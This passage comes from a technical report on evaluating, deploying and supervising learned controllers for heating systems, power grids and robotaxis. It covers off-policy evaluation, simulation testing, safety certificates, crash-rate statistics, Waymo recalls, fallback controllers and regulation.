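The easiest test is to change one input at a time and check whether the model's prediction changes as physics requires. Luo and colleagues chose the models for their chiller plants this way. One such check would have exposed the error in the Indiana house, where the controller's model had learned that sunshine cools the rooms. An engineer could have raised the sunshine input from zero to 500 W/m², kept everything else the same and seen the predicted temperature fall.

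If a policy has no predictive model, engineers can test its commands instead. On an ordinary winter night, for example, a colder forecast shouldn't make the policy heat less. These checks cover only one decision at a time, so they can't show how errors build up over hundreds of decisions.

### Why old logs may say nothing about a new policy

Engineers would like to know how well a policy would have done last winter without having to run it. The standard method reweights the old controller's results:

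$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the old controller chose the recorded action, and $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose it. A recorded action counts for more if the new policy is more likely to choose it than the old controller was, and for less if it is less likely.

Suppose a thermostat chooses each evening whether to keep the flat at 20 °C or let it cool to 17 °C. The old controller always kept it at 20 °C, with an average reward of −35 a night, and the new policy always lets it cool. Every recorded night then gets a weight of zero, so the new policy's estimated reward is 0. Because the recorded rewards are all negative, this estimate is higher than any of them, even though the logs contain no information about letting the flat cool.

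With only a few trials of B, one unusual night can change which policy looks better. If the old controller chose B at random on 1% of 1,000 nights, the estimate depends on about ten nights, each with a weight of 100. If all ten had a reward of −20, the estimate is −20 and the new policy looks better than the old one. If one of them was a very cold night with a reward of −300, the estimate is −48 and the new policy looks worse.

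Longer sequences make the problem far worse, because the weights multiply. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 32 decisions in an eight-hour night. If the old controller chose between two actions at random each time, it would match all 32 of the new policy's choices about once in four billion nights.

Engineers can instead train a model on the logs and use it to predict the results of B. The model always produces a number, but no data directly support that number where the old controller never tried the action. A better solution is to make the old controller vary its settings slightly before the test. If it raises or lowers the water temperature by 1 °C at random each day, 100 days provide about 50 examples of each. Engineers can then use the logs to estimate the effects of similarly small changes, though the logs will still contain few examples of rare harm.

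### Searching for failures in simulation

Closed-loop simulation shows how a policy deals with the consequences of its own decisions. Random test runs consist mostly of easy situations, so engineers search for hard ones by varying the weather, the timing of faults or the behaviour of other drivers until something fails. To estimate how often such failures would happen in normal use, they have to correct for how much more often the tests produce hard situations. If the simulator makes dangerous lane changes 100 times as common as they are on real roads, each resulting crash should count as one hundredth of a crash.

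*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator built to find unknown failures and estimate crash rates. In about 6,000 test runs, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles, compared with once every 538,000 miles for human drivers. The planner received the exact positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights, so the result excludes sensor errors. It also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. A crash rate this high is enough to stop a release, but a low rate in the same simulator would be much weaker evidence that the planner is safe on a real road.

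### A certificate for a heating and cooling policy

In formal verification, engineers prove that a property holds for every state in a defined set, including states that no test has reached. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues applied this method to a trained policy in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (August 2026). Their study used a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco, each treated as one zone. Every ten minutes, the policy chose a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone, aiming to keep them all between 20 and 26 °C.

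The study's main comfort result and its certificate apply to different policies. The first policy left at least one zone outside the comfort band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% for a rule-based controller. Ziadi and colleagues certified a second policy, trained with 99% of the reward weight on comfort. They explain that policies with more weight on energy operate closer to the comfort limits and are harder to certify.

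The method uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a difference in an input can grow in the output. If the constant is 3 and two inputs differ by 0.1, the outputs can differ by at most 0.3. From these constants, Ziadi and colleagues calculate a buffer with four terms:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{4} L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is the assumed largest distance from any possible state to the nearest recorded one, and each $L_i$ bounds how much that distance can change the next room temperatures. The four terms are 0.372 °C for differences in room temperature, 0.277 °C for differences in other measurements such as weather and occupancy, 0.332 °C for differences in the policy's commands, and 0.016 °C for differences in disturbances, a total of 0.997 °C.

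If a state that isn't in the data has a recorded neighbour within those distances, its room temperatures ten minutes later can differ from the neighbour's by at most 0.997 °C. So if every recorded result lies between 20.997 and 25.003 °C, the rooms must stay between 20 and 26 °C. The same argument applies at every later step.

The reported margin of 2.003 °C is half the width (3 °C) of the comfort band minus the buffer. It doesn't mean the rooms stay 2 °C away from their limits. The proof also requires every recorded temperature to be inside the narrower band, and Ziadi and colleagues report only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C. A single recorded temperature of 20.5 °C would fit that description but invalidate the certificate.

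The assumption about distances is a bigger problem. Ziadi and colleagues measured how far each recorded state was from its nearest neighbour and took the largest result, but this doesn't show how far an unrecorded state can be from the data. If the data contain room temperatures of 21.00, 21.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C, the largest distance to a neighbour is 0.01 °C, but a room at 22.5 °C is 1.49 °C from the nearest recorded value. Covering every combination of eight room temperatures between 20 and 26 °C to within the study's 0.0107 °C would take more than 10<sup>19</sup> data points, while a simulated year at ten-minute steps has 52,560.

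The certificate also assumes that the building responds to changes no more strongly than the simulated data showed. Software calculated a proven upper bound on the policy network's sensitivity, but the figure for the building's sensitivity is only the largest found in the data, so the true maximum may be higher. The simulator used idealised equipment and the same occupancy schedule every day. A crowded party or an unusual heatwave could fall outside the simulated conditions. The study's results are therefore evidence from simulation and don't guarantee that even the simulated rooms stay within the limits.

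### From shadow mode to full authority

Shadow mode tests the policy with real sensors, delays and missing data, as the open-loop trial on Interstate 24 did. Engineers learn most when the policy and the old controller disagree strongly. But the old controller still runs the system, which limits the conditions the policy is tested in. If the old controller never lets the flats fall below 20 °C, a month in shadow mode won't show what the policy does at 18 °C.

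At first, the policy might control only one stairwell, during hours when a technician is available, and choose water temperatures within 2 °C of the heating curve. Running the policy and the old controller on alternate days allows a fair comparison. The engineers should also unplug the network cable and disconnect a sensor, because an untested fallback may not work. Each wider temperature range needs its own test, since a policy that does well within 2 °C of the curve may do so only because of that limit.

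Robotaxi companies extend the controller's authority by letting it drive in more areas and for more miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ended driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A company should decide in advance which single events will stop its service, because if it waits for a statistically significant rise in serious injuries, many people will be seriously injured first.

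### How many miles without a death

If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate $p$ per mile, the probability of no events in $n$ miles is $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$.

The rule also applies to buildings. The cooling policy from Zhan's team ran for 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit, so the upper bound on its violation rate is 3 per 2,000 hours, or about 13 a year.

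To show that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher than a human rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles, a company would need 240 million miles without a death. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the current official US rate lower, at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At 1.10, the company would need 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but a full year is a better basis because the rate varies with the season.

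A safe car can easily fail this test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to 431 million miles.

The national fatality rate is also a poor benchmark for a robotaxi, because it includes motorways and counts a death in a two-car crash once, although both cars were involved. Figures from Teoh and colleagues imply that human drivers on ordinary roads in four US urban areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi's rate is lower. The benchmark also depends on the city. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports 8.4 times as many fatal-crash involvements per mile on surface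 streets in Memphis as in Boston.

By September 2026, Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is about the mileage needed for a comparison with the national fatality rate, but the calculation assumes that nobody died in a crash involving the cars. Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so the total is better evidence about how the company releases software than about the latest version. In July 2026, Waymo still considered fatal crashes too rare for a direct comparison.

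### Robotaxis and human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. In the latest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues analysed 127 million driverless Waymo miles up to September 2025. The four researchers, all Waymo employees, compared the cars with human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas and adjusted for location, day and time. Time matters because the human crash rate between midnight and 4 a.m. was two to six times the average, and Waymo drives an unusually large share of its miles at night.

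An independent comparison by Teoh and colleagues, submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The table shows Waymo's crash rate as a percentage of the human rate, so 100% means no difference.

| Study | Type of crash | Waymo rate relative to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Any injury | 18% | 12–23% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Airbag deployed | 14% | 7–20% |
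| Scanlon and colleagues | Serious or fatal injury | 10% | 0–22% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 32% | 25–40% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 19% | 11–32% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Side-on or at an angle | 39% | 26–59% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Hit from behind | 60% | 35–103% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Involving a cyclist | 119% | 38–369% |

For the first row, Waymo estimates 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 80 instead of about 440. The adjustment for time and place accounts for only part of this difference. It raises the human benchmark by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, so without it Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 25 to 31% of the human rate instead of 18%. Waymo's later *From the road* (2026) similarly reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles.

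The evidence is much weaker for some types of crash. The cyclist figure comes from only three Waymo crashes, so the true rate could be far below or far above the human rate. The two studies also overlap because both use Waymo's published mileage and the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA.

Gizmodo objects that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company cites. Waymo replied that the papers were peer-reviewed and that researchers can obtain the raw data. The IIHS study is a better answer, since the researchers don't work for Waymo and reached a similar result for injuries. One weakness of their method is that they judged from each crash report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and many reports contained little detail.

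Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also explain why Waymo's advantage looked smaller in San Francisco, where its crash rate was only 35% below the human rate. Its injury crash rate in the city was 76% below the human rate, which supports this explanation.

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better. Nearly half of the crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many miles its cars drove on such roads, so the comparison doesn't account for slower traffic.

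Another criticism, made by Zipper in a Bloomberg article, is that self-driving cars make mistakes a human wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often such mistakes happen compared with the human mistakes the cars avoid. That is a good answer to the question of whether the cars cause less harm overall. But a fault shared by every car can affect many of them on the same day, for example in a flood, and an average from ordinary days may not include that risk.

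Crash rates also don't show who caused the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of 64 cases. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorway crash in which an SUV driver tried to go around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A full assessment would include whether the Waymo's driving had given the SUV driver a reason to go around it.

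On this evidence, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. The result applies to the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and conventional software, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. It also doesn't extend to other companies. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, says that only Waymo has published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports driverless crashes, but a company could have the same mix as human drivers and crash twice as often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

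## Supervising the controller in service and answering to regulators

Tests cover one version of a controller under one season's conditions. After testing, tenants move, technicians replace pumps and retraining may change the policy, so someone has to keep checking the controller for as long as it runs. A company that owns driverless cars or a power grid also answers to regulators, who can restrict what the controller does or fine the company.

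### What to record and when to step in

Each log entry for the policy that sets the heating-water temperature in a block of flats should contain the inputs, the time of each reading, the command the policy proposed, the command that reached the boiler, the reason for any difference, the room temperatures that followed and the software version. Anyone reviewing the log needs the proposed commands to count overrides and the software version to tell whether a fault began with an update.

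Suppose the policy sends 96 commands a day, and the safety layer changed 2% of them during the test winter, or about two a day. If overrides happened independently, a day with eight or more would occur about once in three years, so it would justify an alarm. But real overrides cluster on cold days, so comparing each day with test days of similar weather is better. A sudden drop to zero overrides is also suspicious, because a safety layer that has crashed may be letting every command through.

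The simplest check for unfamiliar inputs compares each one with its range in the training data, but this misses odd combinations. On cold days, the water returning from the radiators is normally warm. If the outdoor air and the return water are both cold, each reading may look ordinary, but together they suggest a broken sensor or a stopped pump. A measure called the squared Mahalanobis distance detects this:

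$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ holds the current inputs, $\mu$ their averages in the training data and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. Suppose the two temperatures have a correlation of −0.9. $D^2$ is 2.4 if the outdoor temperature is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the return water is 1.5 above, but 45 if both are 1.5 below. For two inputs that follow a bell curve, $D^2$ would exceed 13.8 in only one reading in 1,000 under training conditions.

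Some changes leave every input looking normal. For example, if sludge builds up in the radiators, the rooms warm up less than the model predicts for the same water temperature. The software should therefore also compare its predictions with the results. The thresholds below are examples for the block of flats.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A room below 17 °C, or no valid reading for 30 minutes | The fallback controller takes over at once |
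| $D^2$ above 13.8 for an hour | The fallback controller takes over, and a technician checks the sensors |
| Rooms more than 1 °C colder than predicted for three hours | The fallback controller takes over, and a technician checks the equipment |
| Eight overrides in a day | The policy may only choose temperatures within 2 °C of the heating curve until an engineer has read the log |
| Half of the month's violation budget gone in the first week | The same restriction, until the engineer finds the cause |

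After the fallback controller takes over, it should stay in control until a person has found the cause. If the policy could resume whenever the alarm cleared, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes.

### Retesting after every update

A policy that retrains every night, like one version of the hotel controller, can't go through a winter of field trials each time. Software can still run the physics checks, replay every past failure in the simulator, and compare the old and new policies' commands on the last month of inputs. If any command differs by more than 2 °C, for example, an engineer must approve the new policy. It then runs in one stairwell before the whole building.

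The engineers also need to be able to restore the previous version. They should store the policy together with its safety-layer settings and input scaling, because nobody has tested an old policy with new scaling.

### Who can switch the policy off

| Setting | Who needs to be able to switch it off | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver | The driver, by braking or steering | The driver |
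| Driverless car | Remote staff, and police or firefighters at the scene | A controlled stop, then a person who moves the car |
| Speed-limit signs | Operators in the traffic centre | The rule-based controller |
| Large building | Facility staff on site, and the supplier | The conventional controller |
| Home | Any resident, even without an internet connection | The ordinary thermostat |
| Power grid | The operator on shift | The operator's own decisions, with automatic protection still running |
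| Battery or car charger | The resident, and the battery's own management system | A simple charging rule, or disconnection |

Many people should be able to switch a policy off, with restarts limited to a few. The chiller trials worked this way, and only Trane could restart the controller.

Since July 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles regulation *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required driverless car companies to have remote staff who can immobilise a car or let emergency workers move it. Emergency workers must be able to reach these staff within 30 seconds. If officials close off an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

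Remote access also gives attackers a way in. In January 2024, attackers sent commands to the heating controllers of a district-heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. The security company Dragos reported that the commands caused false measurements and malfunctions, and that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The attack would have defeated most of the protections around a learned policy, though it didn't depend on one, because a safety layer that reads a falsified temperature approves the wrong commands. A separate sensor that doesn't share the network would help, as would a local controller that rejects commands from unknown senders. California requires makers of driverless cars to certify that they meet industry standards for defending against false vehicle commands.

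### Checking whether a fix worked

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

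Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall report filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause the behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus and make it drive on.

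A change in one part of the software therefore turned a harmless feature in another part into a fault. Testing the new prediction method alone could have shown an improvement and missed the fault, so the whole system needs retesting even after a small update.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

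According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district also asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Because the update took 12 days to reach every car, each November incident has to be matched to the version the car was running before it can show that the new software failed.

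On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes a filing in which the agency states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents isn't public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query will also look for the causes of the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

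A majority of the incidents could have come after the update whether the fix worked well or made things worse, depending on the period NHTSA counted. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Suppose 60% of the incidents came afterwards. If NHTSA counted them over the 50 weeks up to the query, the weekly rate fell by about 73%. If it counted only the first nine weeks after the update, the rate rose by half. Waymo's reply doesn't show whether the fix worked either, because police don't cite every violation and schools are closed for much of the summer.

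Comparing the share of stopped school buses that each software version passed illegally would show whether the fix worked. If the faulty version passed one in 200, Waymo would need about 600 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new version does better. A company can measure this share from its own cars, and it should set the target before it releases the fix.

### Closed freeway lanes

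Waymo had to correct its cars' behaviour around closed freeway lanes more than once. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

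The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The update changed both behaviours and made the cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that eight new closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November. The department told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the earlier corrections. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around police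 who were slowing traffic. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

Waymo responded that the construction-site incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

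On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one covers closed freeway lanes and had no software remedy yet. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

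Press counts of the vehicles in these recalls differ. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The lower figure matches the June filing, so the report may have mixed up the two recalls.

Neither the school-bus report nor the June report attributes the faults to reinforcement learning. Both describe software that gave one goal too much priority over another, which can happen in hand-written code or a trained policy. In both freeway cases, restricting where the cars could drive reduced the danger immediately, while the software fix took weeks and still had to be checked on the road. Waymo's recall over flooded roads in May 2026 also began with limits on where the cars could operate. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required an amended report once a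 permanent remedy existed.

### Rules for the road

Most rules for cars, buildings and grids regulate what the equipment does, so they apply equally to a learned policy and a hand-written program. The EU's AI Act is the main exception.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| US defect and crash reporting | In force | Outcomes |
| California permits for driverless cars | In force, with new rules adopted in April 2026 | Outcomes, plus a safety case that must cover AI |
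| UN rules on automated driving | New, and binding only where countries apply them | Outcomes and the maker's safety procedures |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Outcomes |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Duties due to start in December 2027 | The method, including learning in service |
| Grid reliability standards | In force | Outcomes and operating procedures |
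| Heating and hot-water rules | In force | Outcomes |

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve driving software before a company uses it, but the company must report crashes and must notify NHTSA of a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. NHTSA says Waymo told it the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. Crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus fault, however, because no collision had occurred.

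California requires a permit for self-driving cars, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main steps. A maker of ordinary-sized cars must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to carry the public. If an event never occurs in 50,000 miles, the rule of three puts its rate below about six per 100,000 miles. That distance is enough to expose common faults but far too short to estimate the death rate.

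The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe, which must cover "artificial intelligence safety" among other subjects. The company needs an amended permit before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. Retraining the policy is not on that list, so a company could replace the whole network without an amended permit if the cars kept to the same roads, speeds and conditions. This is practical for software that changes often, but it leaves the company to judge each new version until something goes wrong on the road.

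In California, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The company must also send the state a copy of any federal defect report on the day it files the report. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and it can suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall. Robotaxis must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

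California also stopped requiring companies to report every time the automated system was switched off during testing. They now report system failures that affect driving, along with hard braking and cars that get stuck. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the new measure avoids large numbers of reports about routine events unrelated to safety. Routine corrections caused a similar problem in the override counts on Interstate 24.

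The new UN rules, which set a test of no unreasonable risk, bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them. An older UN regulation on software updates, No. 156, requires manufacturers to assess whether each update affects a system that an authority has already approved. This covers updates that install a retrained policy, although the regulation does not mention learning.

Britain's Act holds self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for that driving. The government planned to issue permits for taxi-like and bus-like pilot services from spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme.

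### Rules for grids, heating and hot water

The EU AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, including trained policies, but not programs that only carry out rules written by people. Its high-risk uses include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Policies that switch power lines to relieve overloads, set motorway speed limits or run district-heating networks could therefore count as high-risk. A learning thermostat in one home very probably doesn't, and neither does a policy that only schedules a battery to save money, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

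A high-risk system must keep logs and let a person intervene or stop it. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning in service, changes that the provider defined and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial. A grid controller that retrains every night would therefore need written limits, backed by tests, on how far retraining can change it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. These provisions mostly don't cover cars, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-approval laws.

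Grid standards apply whatever control method an operator uses. In North America, mandatory reliability standards require operators to plan for the loss of equipment, staff their control rooms with certified people and end violations of the most critical limits within 30 minutes. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. EU rules also require transmission operators to follow the N−1 rule. An operator has the same duty to correct an overloaded line whether a learned policy or an employee caused the overload. North American cybersecurity standards also require operators to authorise and document software changes to important control systems, so frequent retraining would create a lot of paperwork.

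Building rules can be precise enough to program directly. From October to May, landlords in New York City must keep flats at 68 °F (20 °C) or above during the day when it is colder than 55 °F (13 °C) outside, and at 62 °F (17 °C) or above at night. The learned controller in the Indiana house could choose any setpoint down to 17 °C. Under New York's rule, that minimum would be acceptable at night but illegal on a cold afternoon. A designer should program both limits with their hours and add a margin, because the law applies to the room's actual temperature, which can fall below the setpoint.

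New York also requires hot water of at least 120 °F (49 °C) at the tap year-round. A policy like the one in the Dutch homes, which could let the tank's target fall to 45 °C, would break that rule. In Britain, landlords and employers must assess and control the risk of Legionella, and under official guidance the water at most hot taps should reach at least 50 °C within a minute of turning them on. A landlord who lets a learned policy control the tank still has that duty and needs temperature records to show that the water stayed hot enough.
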